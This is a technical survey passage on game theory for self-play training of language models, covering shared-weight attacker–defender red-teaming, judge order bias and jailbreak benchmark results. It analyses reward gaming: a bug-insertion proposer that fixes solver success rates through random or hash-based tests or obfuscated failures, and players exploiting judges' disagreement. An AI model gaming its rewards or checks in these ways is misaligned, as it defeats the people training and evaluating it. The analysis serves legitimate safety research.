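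If a single weight w sets the probability p(w), ordinary gradient ascent moves w at the rate p′(w)g, where g is the payoff gained per unit of probability. The probability then moves at the rate p′(w)²g. Dividing the gradient by p′(w)² makes the probability move at the rate g, as if the player controlled it directly.

The correction matters most for rare answers. With softmax and two answers, p′(w) = p(1 − p). If a good answer has a probability of 0.001, ordinary gradient ascent raises it about 1,000 times more slowly than Hedge does with the same step size.

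With the correction, an averaged version of play approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√t in any hidden monotone game with Lipschitz losses. If the hidden game is strongly monotone, the current strategies converge at a rate of 1/t with noisy gradients and exponentially with exact ones. Two small networks trained this way on rock-paper-scissors both converged to the equilibrium, in which each move has probability one third.

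### How plausible are the conditions for a large model?

Sakos and colleagues' theorems require four conditions. The Jacobian in the table is the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. It has full rank if, for every direction, some small change in the weights moves the strategy that way.

| Condition | Why the theorem needs it | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| The map from weights to strategies is smooth | Small steps must have predictable effects | Plausible while the weights stay bounded |
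| The Jacobian has full rank at every setting of the weights | A flat point can become a false equilibrium, like w = 1 | Impossible over all answers |
| The network can approximate every strategy in a convex set | The equilibrium might otherwise be out of reach | Unrealistic over all answers |
| The hidden game is monotone | Otherwise even direct control of strategies may not converge | Holds for a fixed, antisymmetric judge |

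Full rank requires at least as many weights as the strategy has dimensions. With 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers, no model comes close.

The condition is more plausible for the answers in one batch of training. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with COMAL, each iteration used five answers to each of about 10,000 instructions. The relative probabilities of five answers can vary in four independent ways, so the batch had about 40,000 dimensions. The model had 1.5 billion weights, which is easily enough, though the number alone doesn't guarantee full rank. But a guarantee for the batch would cover only the game over those 50,000 answers, and the next iteration drew new ones.

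Full rank can also hold in theory but help little in practice. Under softmax, changing the weights barely changes an answer's probability when that probability is close to zero. Equilibria usually give gibberish a probability of zero, so the map from weights to probabilities becomes nearly flat in some directions as the policy approaches an equilibrium.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove rather than assume that the Jacobian keeps full rank during training for one kind of network. Each player has its own network with a single hidden layer, random Gaussian starting weights and a strongly convex penalty on its outputs. If the hidden layers are wide enough, the Jacobian starts far from losing rank. The proof then bounds the total distance the weights travel, so they never reach a region where the Jacobian loses rank. With high probability, alternating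 gradient descent-ascent converges exponentially fast to a true equilibrium.

The required width grows with n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input features. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 features, this comes to a billion hidden units, ignoring constants and a factor for the penalty's strength. The layers of large language models are typically thousands or tens of thousands of units wide.

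Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis regard depth as the main gap between their theorem and practice, since practical networks have many layers. Self-play with a language model adds another gap, because training starts from a trained model rather than random weights. The theorem also depends on alternating updates, since simultaneous ones can diverge in hidden convex-concave games. Alternating updates require separate weights for each player, but a model playing its own current copy has only one set.

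## What changes when opposing roles share the same weights?

In preference self-play, both players have the same task. The model plays a frozen copy of itself, so each update changes only the learner. When one network plays both attacker and defender, the roles have opposed goals, and every update changes how the network plays both.

A developer can compute the defender's update against a frozen attacker and the attacker's update against a frozen defender, but both updates go into the same weights, so training one role can still change how the model plays the other.

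### Matching pennies with one parameter

In matching pennies, the attacker and the defender each choose heads or tails. The defender wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. If the defender plays heads with probability p and the attacker with probability q, the defender's expected payoff is

V(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The only equilibrium is p = q = ½, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose a network has a single parameter, p, and plays heads with that probability in both roles, so q = p. The defender's gradient is 2(2q − 1). The attacker minimizes V, so its gradient is −2(2p − 1). The two gradients add up to zero at every p, so training never moves p from its initial value.

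At p = 0.9 the defender earns 0.64 per round against its own attacker. An attacker with separate weights could reduce that to −0.8 by always playing tails. The defender's regret is 0.16 per round, the amount it would gain by always playing heads, and the attacker's is 1.44, the amount it would gain by always playing tails. The duality gap is the sum of these regrets, 1.6, and it never shrinks.

Sampling makes things worse. Suppose the trained weight is the log-odds of heads, where p is the probability of heads. When the two roles' choices match, their updates cancel and the weight doesn't change. A mismatch moves it up or down by a fixed amount with equal probability. Mismatches become rare as p approaches 0 or 1, so a long run spends most of its time near those extremes, where an outside attacker wins almost every round.

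The minimax theorem doesn't apply to this network because it requires that every strategy of one player can be paired with every strategy of the other, and here only pairs with p = q are possible. If the defender commits first, the attacker can only copy it, so the defender can choose p = 1 and secure a payoff of 1. If the attacker commits first, it can choose ½ and limit the defender's payoff to 0. Committing first is therefore an advantage, which is impossible in an ordinary zero-sum game. The set of reachable pairs is still convex, so the missing condition is that the players choose independently.

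Sharing weights is an extreme case of the joint constraints that Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis needed for their hardness result. Anagnostides and colleagues prove the same result more simply, using a joint constraint that forces the two players' strategies to be close to each other.

### When the gradients add and when they cancel

The preference game also makes both players use the same policy, but it doesn't have this problem. To see why, let M be the first player's payoff matrix and x the mix that both roles play. The first player's gradient is Mx and the second's is −Mᵀx, so the shared update is

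Mx − Mᵀx = (M − Mᵀ)x

When both roles share the same weights, only the antisymmetric part of the payoff matrix M affects training. In the preference game, M is antisymmetric, so the two roles' gradients are equal and add up. In matching pennies, M is symmetric, so the gradients cancel.

Most games have both parts, which can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose the defender in matching pennies loses only 0.8, instead of 1, when it plays heads against tails. In equilibrium it plays heads 52.6% of the time. But if both roles share one parameter p, the probability of playing heads, their gradients add up to 0.2 at every p, so training raises p to 1. An outside attacker can then win 0.8 every round by always playing tails.

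*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) proves that in symmetric zero-sum games with many steps, the gradient of one player's return through both copies of the weights is zero. The preference game has the same problem without a frozen opponent. In matching pennies, by contrast, each player has an incentive to change its strategy, and the two incentives cancel. When a symmetric game isn't zero-sum, the update in *Best Response Shaping* is equivalent to training both players on the sum of their rewards. The paper uses it to encourage cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

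### How shared weights couple two strategies

A language model receives a role prompt, so it can play differently as attacker and defender, and sharing weights only partly couples the two roles. The derivation below does not come from a published paper, but it only adapts the standard argument for separate players.

Let x be the defender's strategy, y the attacker's, and z the pair (x, y). The defender's payoff is u(x, y). The matrix Jₓ contains the derivative of each entry of x with respect to each weight, and J_y contains the same derivatives for y. Stacking Jₓ and J_y gives J. The vector g(z) contains the usual game gradients, ∇ₓu for the defender and −∇_y u for the attacker.

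1. Training adds the two roles' gradients, so the weights θ move at the rate dθ/dt = Jₓᵀ∇ₓu − J_yᵀ∇_y u = Jᵀg(z).
2. The strategies move by J times the change in the weights, so dz/dt = JJᵀg(z).
3. Writing K for JJᵀ gives dz/dt = K g(z).

The blocks of K that link the two roles, JₓJ_yᵀ and its transpose, are zero when the roles have separate weights. With shared weights these blocks are usually nonzero, so an update meant for the defender also changes the attacker.

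Suppose that K is constant and invertible, that the strategies have no constraints, and that u is concave in x and convex in y. For any two pairs z and z′, the last condition implies

⟨z − z′, g(z) − g(z′)⟩ ≤ 0

Now start training from two different points and measure the squared distance between the runs as ⟨z − z′, K⁻¹(z − z′)⟩. Its rate of change is

2⟨K⁻¹(z − z′), K(g(z) − g(z′))⟩ = 2⟨z − z′, g(z) − g(z′)⟩ ≤ 0

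K and its inverse cancel, so the rescaled distance between the two runs never increases. If one run is at an equilibrium, the other never gets further from it. The same holds in ordinary distance for players with separate weights. The argument doesn't prove convergence in either case, because play can still circle.

The rescaling can hide a lot. Suppose a network for matching pennies has two weights, with

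p = ½ + 0.9975w₁ + 0.0707w₂ and q = ½ + 0.9975w₁ − 0.0707w₂

The first weight moves both roles together and the second moves them apart. The model can now reach every pair of probabilities, so the minimax theorem applies again. K has 1 on its diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere, so it is invertible. But if training starts at p = 0.52 and q = 0.48, very close to the equilibrium, small steps move it around a long, thin ellipse that passes through p = q = 0.78. An outside attacker would win 0.56 per round against the defender at that point. With separate weights and the same start, neither probability would go above 0.53. Each lap also takes seven times as long with shared weights.

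The protection disappears if any of its conditions fails:

- If K is singular, some changes of strategy are out of reach. Training can then stop at a point where both players could gain by moving, as in the one-parameter game, where every entry of K is 1.
- If K changes during training, the rate of change of the distance gains an extra term, ⟨z − z*, (dK⁻¹/dt)(z − z*)⟩, where z* is the equilibrium. In a game like matching pennies, the payoffs exert no pull towards the equilibrium that could offset this term.
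- If the strategies are probabilities, a step may have to be projected back into the allowed range. That projection can increase the rescaled distance.

A large language model playing both sides breaks all three conditions. Its K is singular because it has far fewer weights than possible answers, and K changes as the weights do. Players with separate weights also have these two problems, which is why the theorems on hidden monotone games need such strong assumptions, but updating one player can't change the other.

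The linking blocks also determine whether the two roles' gradients conflict. Suppose the gradients have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is c. After a small joint step, each role's gain against its current opponent is (1 + c) times what it would have gained from its own gradient alone. In the preference game c is 1, with separate weights it is 0, and in one-parameter matching pennies it is −1 when p isn't ½. For an attacker and defender in one language model, c could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

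### A player that can't tell which role it has

In game theory, a player has imperfect recall if it forgets something and so can't tell some of its situations apart. The one-parameter network resembles such a player because it makes two decisions, one in each role, and has to use the same p for both.

With imperfect recall, it can matter whether a player picks a complete plan at random before the game or randomises afresh at each decision. The two methods are equivalent with perfect recall, but La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, point out that they may differ for a defender with limited memory of a conversation. They also differ in matching pennies when one network plays both roles. If a developer picks at random between an always-heads network and an always-tails network, and uses the chosen one in both roles, the choices always match and the defender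 earns 1. If one network flips a fair coin in each role, the defender earns 0 on average.

Anagnostides and colleagues note that a zero-sum game between teams is like a two-player game with imperfect recall, where each team acts as one player whose separate decisions can't be coordinated. Such games generally have a duality gap even when everyone randomises, so the minimax theorem fails. Many problems that are easy with perfect recall also become computationally hard.

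The analogy is limited because a forgetful player normally maximises a single payoff, whereas the network's two roles have payoffs that sum to zero at every p. A language model's role prompt also supplies the information that the one-parameter network lacks.

The prompt creates a different problem after training, because users can write prompts too. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model which writes harmful attacks when suitably prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. If users can reproduce the attacker's instructions, the deployed model will write attacks for them. But it might still refuse the harmful requests in those attacks, as it learned to do in the defender role.

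### Self-RedTeam

Self-RedTeam, the attacker-defender method of Liu and colleagues, trains its shared weights on the losses of both roles in every batch. Its external judge is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier. Each role reasons before it writes, and its opponent sees only the final text. Half of the training prompts go through the attacker, and the rest straight to the defender.

Liu and colleagues report that normalising advantages separately for each role was critical for a single model to learn from the roles' opposite rewards. An advantage measures how much better an output did than expected, and normalising it means subtracting the role's average and dividing by the role's standard deviation.

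Suppose the defender earns +1 in 90% of rounds and −1 in the rest, and the attacker earns the opposite. Pooling the roles gives an average of zero, so the update makes most of the defender's outputs more likely and most of the attacker's less likely, whether or not they were good for their role. If each role's rewards are instead normalized by that role's own mean and standard deviation, a defender's win counts for +0.33 and a loss for −3, while an attacker's win counts for +3 and a loss for −0.33. Each of the attacker's rare wins then has nine times the weight of a loss.

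Normalising rewards separately for each role reduces noise, but it can't remove a conflict between the gradients. Subtracting an average doesn't change the expected gradient, and when the rewards are exactly opposite, both roles have the same standard deviation, so dividing by it scales both gradients equally. In one-parameter matching pennies, the normalised gradients still cancel.

Side rewards can change the balance between the two roles' gradients. If the attacker's reward for preserving the request's intent raises the standard deviation of its rewards, normalisation gives its gradient less weight than the defender's. In matching pennies, more weight on the defender pushes p towards 0 or 1, while more weight on the attacker pushes it towards the equilibrium. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also trains one policy in both roles, sets the balance with an explicit parameter. It credits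 the zero-sum reward with stabilising training and preventing degenerate solutions, but in matching pennies a zero-sum reward guarantees neither once the roles share a parameter.

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 14 benchmarks, 11 with fixed prompts and three with attacks that adapt to the model. On the fixed tests of refusing harmful requests, the four models that already had safety training improved by an average of 33% to 45% relative to their starting scores. The adaptive attacks succeeded 31% less often on average across the three Qwen models. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B:

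| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, successful attacks | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench with adversarial prompts, successful attacks | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| PAIR (adaptive, one turn), successful attacks | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| X-Teaming (adaptive, several turns), successful attacks | 76% | 66% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 96.9% |

The gains don't seem to come only from overfitting to the training judge, since other models scored the adaptive attacks. A version of the same model trained only as a defender, on fixed attacks, still gave harmful answers to 50.5% of the WildJailbreak attacks. Both versions also trained on ordinary chat examples to preserve their general abilities, so the comparison suggests that training against an attacker that keeps learning helps.

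The defender improved, so the roles' gradients can't have cancelled completely. But the attacker's success rate fell during training, which would happen if the defender got stronger or if the shared weights held the attacker back. The attacks stayed varied, though that doesn't necessarily mean they were strong. No single tactic accounted for more than 30% of them, while an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86% of the time.

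### Do separate weights work better?

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) and AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) both use separate weights. *MAGIC* claims that sharing weights between opposed roles inevitably makes their gradients conflict. That is too strong in general, because the linking blocks of K could be small or could even make the gradients agree. MAGIC trains the attacker on worked examples of rewriting prompts, then alternates between the roles every 15 steps, freezing one while the other learns. Its rewards are zero-sum apart from a formatting reward for the attacker.

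In Wen and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time against MAGIC and 44.2% against Self-RedTeam, compared with 70.1% for the original model. Several differences besides weight sharing could explain the gap between MAGIC and Self-RedTeam. Qwen3Guard, the classifier used to train MAGIC, also scored both models, whereas Liu and colleagues' standard Self-RedTeam method trains against WildGuard. MAGIC also used a different learning algorithm, dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and didn't mix in ordinary chat examples.

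The teams' ablations show how much such differences can matter. Wen and colleagues trained one defender with no attacker, and WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it only 12.7% of the time. However, it answered just half of the harmless requests in that benchmark. Liu and colleagues' defender-only model, trained without the chat examples, had an attack success rate of 51.4% despite being twice as large. Neither model trained as an attacker, so sharing weights between roles can't explain the difference of almost 39 percentage points.

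AdvGame trains separate attacker and defender models at the same time. Its rewards aren't zero-sum, because Paulus and colleagues worried that an attacker could win a zero-sum game by making the defender write gibberish. Instead, the attacker tries to get a helpful answer to a harmful request or an evasive answer to a harmless one. The judge compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring them one at a time. During training, the outputs come from a moving average of recent weights. Using separate models also lets the developer choose a different starting point for each role. The standard Llama model refused to write attacks, so the attacker started from a version with the safety training removed.

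Paulus and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam and several versions of AdvGame on the same benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B.

| Defender | Weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with GRPO and numerical scores | Separate | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
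| AdvGame, main version | Separate | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Main version, attacker not trained to win | Separate | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Main version, judge scores answers singly | Separate | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Main version, no moving average | Separate | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The third row is the closest to Self-RedTeam because it uses GRPO, which is similar to Self-RedTeam's reinforcement learning method. It does much better on WildJailbreak and slightly better on the other two tests, but it changes the rewards as well as separating the weights. Without the moving average, AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests, so the main version's advantage depends heavily on training choices unrelated to weight sharing.

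Developers can also separate the roles, using less memory, by giving each its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) does this for agents that browse the web, and La Malfa and colleagues do it with three frozen language models. Only one copy of the large model has to be in memory because the roles still share most of their weights. No trainable weight affects both roles, so the linking blocks of K are exactly zero.

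None of the benchmark comparisons above isolates the effect of sharing weights. Measuring the cosine between the two roles' gradients would test directly for conflict, but a single measurement can mislead. In the two-weight version of matching pennies, the cosine switches between −0.99 and 0.99 during each lap. A cleaner test would train the same model twice, once with one adapter for both roles and once with an adapter for each, keeping the judge, rewards and algorithm the same. Training a new attacker against each finished defender would then show which defender is easier to exploit.

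## Is the game still zero-sum when the model judges for one player?

If the attacker and the defender have separate weights, they choose independently, but their payoffs are opposed only if both are based on the same verdicts. Suppose an external judge scores the attacker and a frozen copy of the model scores the defender. Neither judge changes during training, so the only assumption in doubt is that one player's gain is the other's loss.

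### Two judges in one game

Let P(i, j) be the probability that the external judge awards the round to the first player when the players choose i and j, and let M(i, j) be the frozen copy's probability of doing so. The first player receives P(i, j) and the second receives 1 − M(i, j), so together they receive

1 + P(i, j) − M(i, j)

The players' payoffs sum to a constant only if the judges agree or differ by the same amount on every pair. Both players do well on pairs where the external judge favors the first player and the copy favors the second, so both have an incentive to find such pairs.

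In the game below, the attacker sends a plain or a disguised request, and the defender answers carefully or carelessly. The attacker's payoff is the external judge's probability that the answer is harmful. The defender's payoff is the copy's probability that the answer is safe. The judges agree except on careless answers to disguised requests, where the copy misses the harm.

| Request and answer | Harmful, says external judge | Harmful, says frozen copy | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
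|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, careful | 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Plain, careless | 30% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Disguised, careful | 20% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Disguised, careless | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The attacker always scores higher with a disguised request than with a plain one, and the defender scores higher against a disguised request by answering carelessly. The only equilibrium is therefore a disguised request with a careless answer, which the external judge rates harmful 90% of the time. If the external judge scored both players, the defender would answer carefully, and the answer would be rated harmful 20% of the time. A developer who compared the two judges only on plain requests would have found no disagreement.

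Circular preferences alone don't stop the game from being zero-sum. In the three-answer game, no ranking fits the judge's preferences, but the same judge scores both players, so their chances of winning sum to 1 for every pair of answers.

### A bound for nearly constant-sum games

If the judges almost agree, the regret proof still gives something. The bound below doesn't come from a published paper; it is the standard proof with one extra term. Let u₁ and u₂ be the players' payoffs and s their sum, and suppose s is within δ of some constant for every pair of actions. The current payoffs no longer cancel out of the duality gap, which becomes

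gap(x, y) = (the largest u₁(x′, y) over all x′) + (the largest u₂(x, y′) over all y′) − s(x, y)

1. Add the two players' regrets and divide by T. As in the original proof, linear payoffs give (R₁ + R₂)/T = maxₓ u₁(x, ȳ) + max_y u₂(x̄, y) − (1/T) Σₜ s(xₜ, yₜ).
2. Compare this with the gap at the average strategies. The two maxima are the same, which leaves gap(x̄, ȳ) = (R₁ + R₂)/T + [(1/T) Σₜ s(xₜ, yₜ) − s(x̄, ȳ)].
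3. Both terms in the square brackets are within δ of the same constant, so they differ by at most 2δ. Therefore

gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ (R₁ + R₂)/T + 2δ

With two judges, δ is the largest value of |P(i, j) − M(i, j)|. The same limit applies to the gap in the game where the external judge scores both players. If the judges never differ by more than 0.02, their disagreement can add at most 0.04 to the gap.

In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright prove a related result for any number of players. For two players, their general bound is 3δ for each player, or 6δ for the gap. The direct calculation gives a tighter bound because it adds the regrets before bounding anything.

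The bound is weak because δ is the worst disagreement between the judges, not the typical one. In the attacker-defender game δ is 0.8, so the bound is 1.6, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1 when one judge scores both players. The actual gap at the equilibrium is 0.7 by the external judge's verdicts. If the judges differed by 0.8 on one pair in 10,000 and agreed on the rest, their average disagreement would be 0.00008, but δ would still be 0.8. A low average over random pairs offers little reassurance here, because training rewards the attacker for finding the exception and the defender for going along with it.

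The expression in square brackets can also be written as a covariance. It is positive when the players tend to choose high-sum pairs in the same rounds, and it is zero if the sum splits into a part that depends only on the first player's action and a part that depends only on the second's. Each player can then ignore the part it doesn't control, and the incentives match those of a zero-sum game. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) covers a wider class of such games. Moulin and Vial, who called this class strategically zero-sum in 1978, showed that fictitious play converges in all of them.

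### When order bias is harmless

A single judge can also break the constant sum if its verdict depends on which answer it reads first. Let q(i, j) be the probability that it picks answer i when i comes first and j second. Suppose the developer queries the judge twice about each pair, once in each order, and scores each player only on the query where its answer comes first. The players' payoffs are then q(i, j) and q(j, i). If the judge picks the first of two identical answers 60% of the time, both players receive 0.6 and the payoffs sum to 1.2.

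Using one query for both players would keep the sum at 1, but then the player in first position would have an advantage. With two queries the seats are symmetric and the sum is the problem. To see when it matters, split q into two parts:

- p(i, j) = ½[q(i, j) + 1 − q(j, i)], the preference averaged over both orders
- b(i, j) = ½[q(i, j) + q(j, i) − 1], the bonus for coming first

Then q = p + b, and the payoffs sum to 1 + 2b(i, j). If b is 0.1 for every pair, each player gets an extra 0.1 whatever it does, so neither player's incentives change.

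If b(i, j) = h(i) + h(j), where h depends on a single answer, average play still approaches an equilibrium. But the game now gives extra reward to answers with a high h, so the equilibrium may move.

Other kinds of bias give the players a shared interest. Suppose that in the three-answer game the judge picks the first of two identical answers 65% of the time but has no order bias when the answers differ. If both players always give a, each earns 0.65, while switching to c would earn only 0.60, so always giving a is an equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium, but play spirals away from it. Under the replicator equation, the relative entropy to it rises at 0.15 times the squared distance from it, and from almost every start, play ends with both players always giving a. An outside opponent who always gives c would beat that policy 60% of the time if the judge saw both orders.

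The example exaggerates a real pattern. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that order bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. With separate queries, two players who write nearly interchangeable answers could both receive the bonus.

### Averaging both orders

The fix is to give the first player a payoff of p(i, j) and the second p(j, i), which always sum to 1. This takes two calls to the judge per pair. Another version picks the order at random, makes one call, and gives the winner 1 and the loser 0, which produces the same expected payoffs with more noise. In both versions, the two players' payoffs must come from the same verdicts.

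Averaging over both orders makes the game constant-sum but doesn't recover information the judge never used. Suppose the judge ignores the content in half of its comparisons of a with c and picks whichever comes first. After averaging, c beats a 55% of the time instead of 60%. The equilibrium moves from 29% on a, 14% on b and 57% on c to 31%, 8% and 62%. Under the original preferences, the new mix has an exploitability of 0.015. If the judge ignored the content equally often for every pair, all the margins would shrink by the same factor and the equilibrium wouldn't move.

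### How much order bias do judges have?

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the first-listed answer's win rate was within half a percentage point of 50%. It was 8.3 points away for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. If a developer scored each player in a separate query that listed that player first, Qwen 3 8B's two payoffs would miss a sum of 1 by about 0.38 on average. Repeating the queries wouldn't reduce this bias, because Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable of the 21 judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. The team switched off the judges' built-in reasoning, and turning it on might change these results.

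The bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. But in 794 of the 908 summary comparisons that *BayesJudge* (2026) classed as biased, the same model picked whichever summary came second in both orders. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 runs with several judges, which chose the first text between 10.9% and 92.3% of the time. In the median run, the order of the texts decided the verdict on 40% of the items.

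Some of this variation is harmless because each prompt is a separate game. A bias can differ between prompts as long as it is the same for every pair of answers to one prompt. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger preference for the first answer in English, Norwegian and Spanish than in Hindi, Yoruba and French. That difference alone wouldn't give two players answering the same prompt any shared interest.

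A judge with almost no position bias on average can still have a bias that varies with the answers. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 showed almost no overall preference for either position, yet it kept its verdict only 78% of the time when the answers were swapped. The average across the twelve judges was 64.8%. Random noise could explain some of the changed verdicts, because each judge gave only one response per query.

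*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) helps separate the two explanations. It tested a model called JEV on comparisons of political statements. In one study, the average order bias was only 0.003, but swapping the order of the statements reversed 8.5% of the verdicts. Repeating identical queries changed the winner in just 1.4% of cases, so most of the reversals were due to order, with biases in opposite directions cancelling in the average. The sum of the payoffs would vary from pair to pair, and an audit of average bias would miss this variation.

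### Coarse correlated equilibria

If the payoffs aren't close to constant-sum, low regret still guarantees a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution μ over pairs of actions such that, for every fixed action i′,

the average of u₁(i, j) under μ ≥ the average of u₁(i′, j) under μ

and likewise for the second player. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) gives the rate: after T rounds, the distribution of joint play misses this condition by at most the players' average regret.

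The guarantee applies only to the pair of policies trained together. MacQueen and Wright use a coordination game in which two players earn 1 each if they both choose a or both choose b, and nothing otherwise. One training run may settle on a and another on b. Each policy is a best response to its training partner, but a player from one run earns nothing when paired with a player from the other.

Suppose two players each earn 1 if they both choose a or both choose b, and 0 if one chooses a and the other b. Each also has a safe action that pays 0.75 whatever the other player does. If they alternate between both choosing a and both choosing b, they earn 1 in every round. No fixed action would earn more than 0.75, so neither has any regret, and their joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But each player's average strategy is half a and half b. If they play those averages independently,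 each expects to earn 0.5 and could gain 0.25 by switching to the safe action, so the averages have a duality gap of 0.5. MacQueen and Wright point out that learners can become correlated like this through their shared history, which a new opponent after training doesn't have.

Self-play can still work well outside constant-sum games. MacQueen and Wright trained players for three-player Leduc poker, a small poker game, in 30 sets of self-play runs. They looked for a sum of two-player constant-sum games that matched the payoffs near the strategies the players had learned. The average mismatch was 0.009, and the resulting upper bounds on a player's losses against players from other runs were about 2.5 times the measured losses. A toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, gave a much worse fit. For a language model, however, a small mismatch δ near the trained policies only covers opponents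 who stay close to those policies, and a user trying to break the model has no reason to stay close to them.

### Who gets the self-assessed reward in Language Self-Play?

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* adds self-judgement to both players' rewards. Its Challenger writes an instruction, its Solver writes several answers, and an external reward model scores the answers, with V as the average score. In some early experiments with a different reward model, the zero-sum version eventually produced nonsense, and the Solver began answering most instructions in Python.

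The full method therefore adds a quality score from 0 to 7, assigned by a frozen copy of the starting model. Let V_Q be the average quality score of the answers to one instruction.

| Role | Zero-sum version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Solver, average over its answers | V | V + V_Q |
| Challenger | −V | −V + V_Q |
| Sum | 0 | 2V_Q |

When the two roles' payoffs are added, the external scores cancel and the self-assessed score counts twice, so both roles gain from exchanges that the frozen copy rates highly. If the self-assessed score enters at full scale, the sum ranges from 0 to 14, so δ is 7.

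Two of the seven points depend only on the instruction. One is for whether the task is identifiable, and the other is for whether the instruction is clear and specific. The Solver can't influence these points, and they cancel when training compares several of its answers to the same instruction with each other. They give the Challenger a reason to write clearly but don't create a common interest. The other five points also depend on the answer. They still leave a range of 0 to 10, so the 2δ bound gives no useful guarantee.

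The experiments started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and measured how often each trained model beat it on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge. The starting model's score was one third, because wins, ties and losses against itself count as equally likely. From that model, the full method reached 40.6% and the zero-sum version 40.1%. From a model that ordinary reinforcement learning had already brought to 40.9%, the full method reached 43.1%, while the zero-sum version ended at 40.0%. These differences are small for a benchmark of 805 instructions. They are consistent with the claim that the shared reward keeps training useful for longer, but they don't show whether the players approached any equilibrium.

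### Can a proposer stop the solver from learning?

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train one model both to insert bugs into real software, as the proposer, and to repair them, as the solver. The solver makes eight attempts at each valid bug and earns +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Let s be the fraction of attempts that succeed. The proposer earns 1 − 1.8s if s is above zero and −0.8 if s is zero. It earns −1 if the bug fails automatic checks, such as whether it breaks some tests.

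When s is above zero, the proposer's reward and the solver's average reward sum to 0.2s, so the game is nearly zero-sum. If every attempt fails, the sum drops to −1.8, so both roles share an interest in avoiding unsolvable bugs.

Wei and colleagues nevertheless argue that a clever enough proposer could end the learning. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, the proposer's expected reward is

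1 − 1.8r − 1.8(1 − r)⁸

This peaks at r ≈ 0.26, close to the paper's own estimate of around 0.2. The proposer's best outcome is therefore a task that the solver completes about a quarter of the time, and it may be able to fix that rate directly:

1. It writes a test that passes at random with the chosen probability, whatever the solver does.
2. If the rules forbid random tests, it computes the result from a hash of the submitted code, which looks random across different attempts.
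3. If it can't change the tests, it hides a random failure in the program and obfuscates the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find it.

The first two are dominant strategies, meaning they are best for the proposer however the solver plays. Wei and colleagues concede that the third isn't technically dominant, because the solver could still make the program worse, though it has no reason to. Under a random test, every solver policy earns the same average reward, so the solver has no regret and no useful gradient, and the players are at an exact equilibrium with a duality gap of zero.

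Making the rewards exactly opposed wouldn't help, because the proposer could then win by setting impossible tasks. One player could decide the other's payoff without any skill, which the rules of chess and Go don't allow.

A proposer with fewer options could pick one kind of task and adjust only the difficulty, for instance by lengthening the numbers in a multiplication. Wei and colleagues call this tunnel vision. The proposer could also chain tasks so that the solver has to complete them all. If the solver completes each task 70% of the time, it completes a chain of four 24% of the time. If it improves to 90%, it completes a chain of 13 25% of the time. The proposer keeps its ideal success rate, but the solver practises only one narrow skill. The proposer in *Absolute Zero* could use the same strategy.

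Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on large and varied collections of real code, keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, and stopping self-play before it reaches such strategies. Their run lasted 150 training steps and raised the model's scores by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of software repair. Removing the solver's success rate from the proposer's reward made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suspect that this rate, a single noisy number per bug, was too weak a signal to teach the proposer to control difficulty. If so, the run didn't test the argument, which concerns a proposer that can control difficulty.

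## What happens when the judge changes as the player learns?

The judges in the previous section could disagree with each other, but each kept the same preferences throughout training. With a live self-judge, an update that changes the model's answers can also change which answers it prefers.

### Where the regret proof breaks

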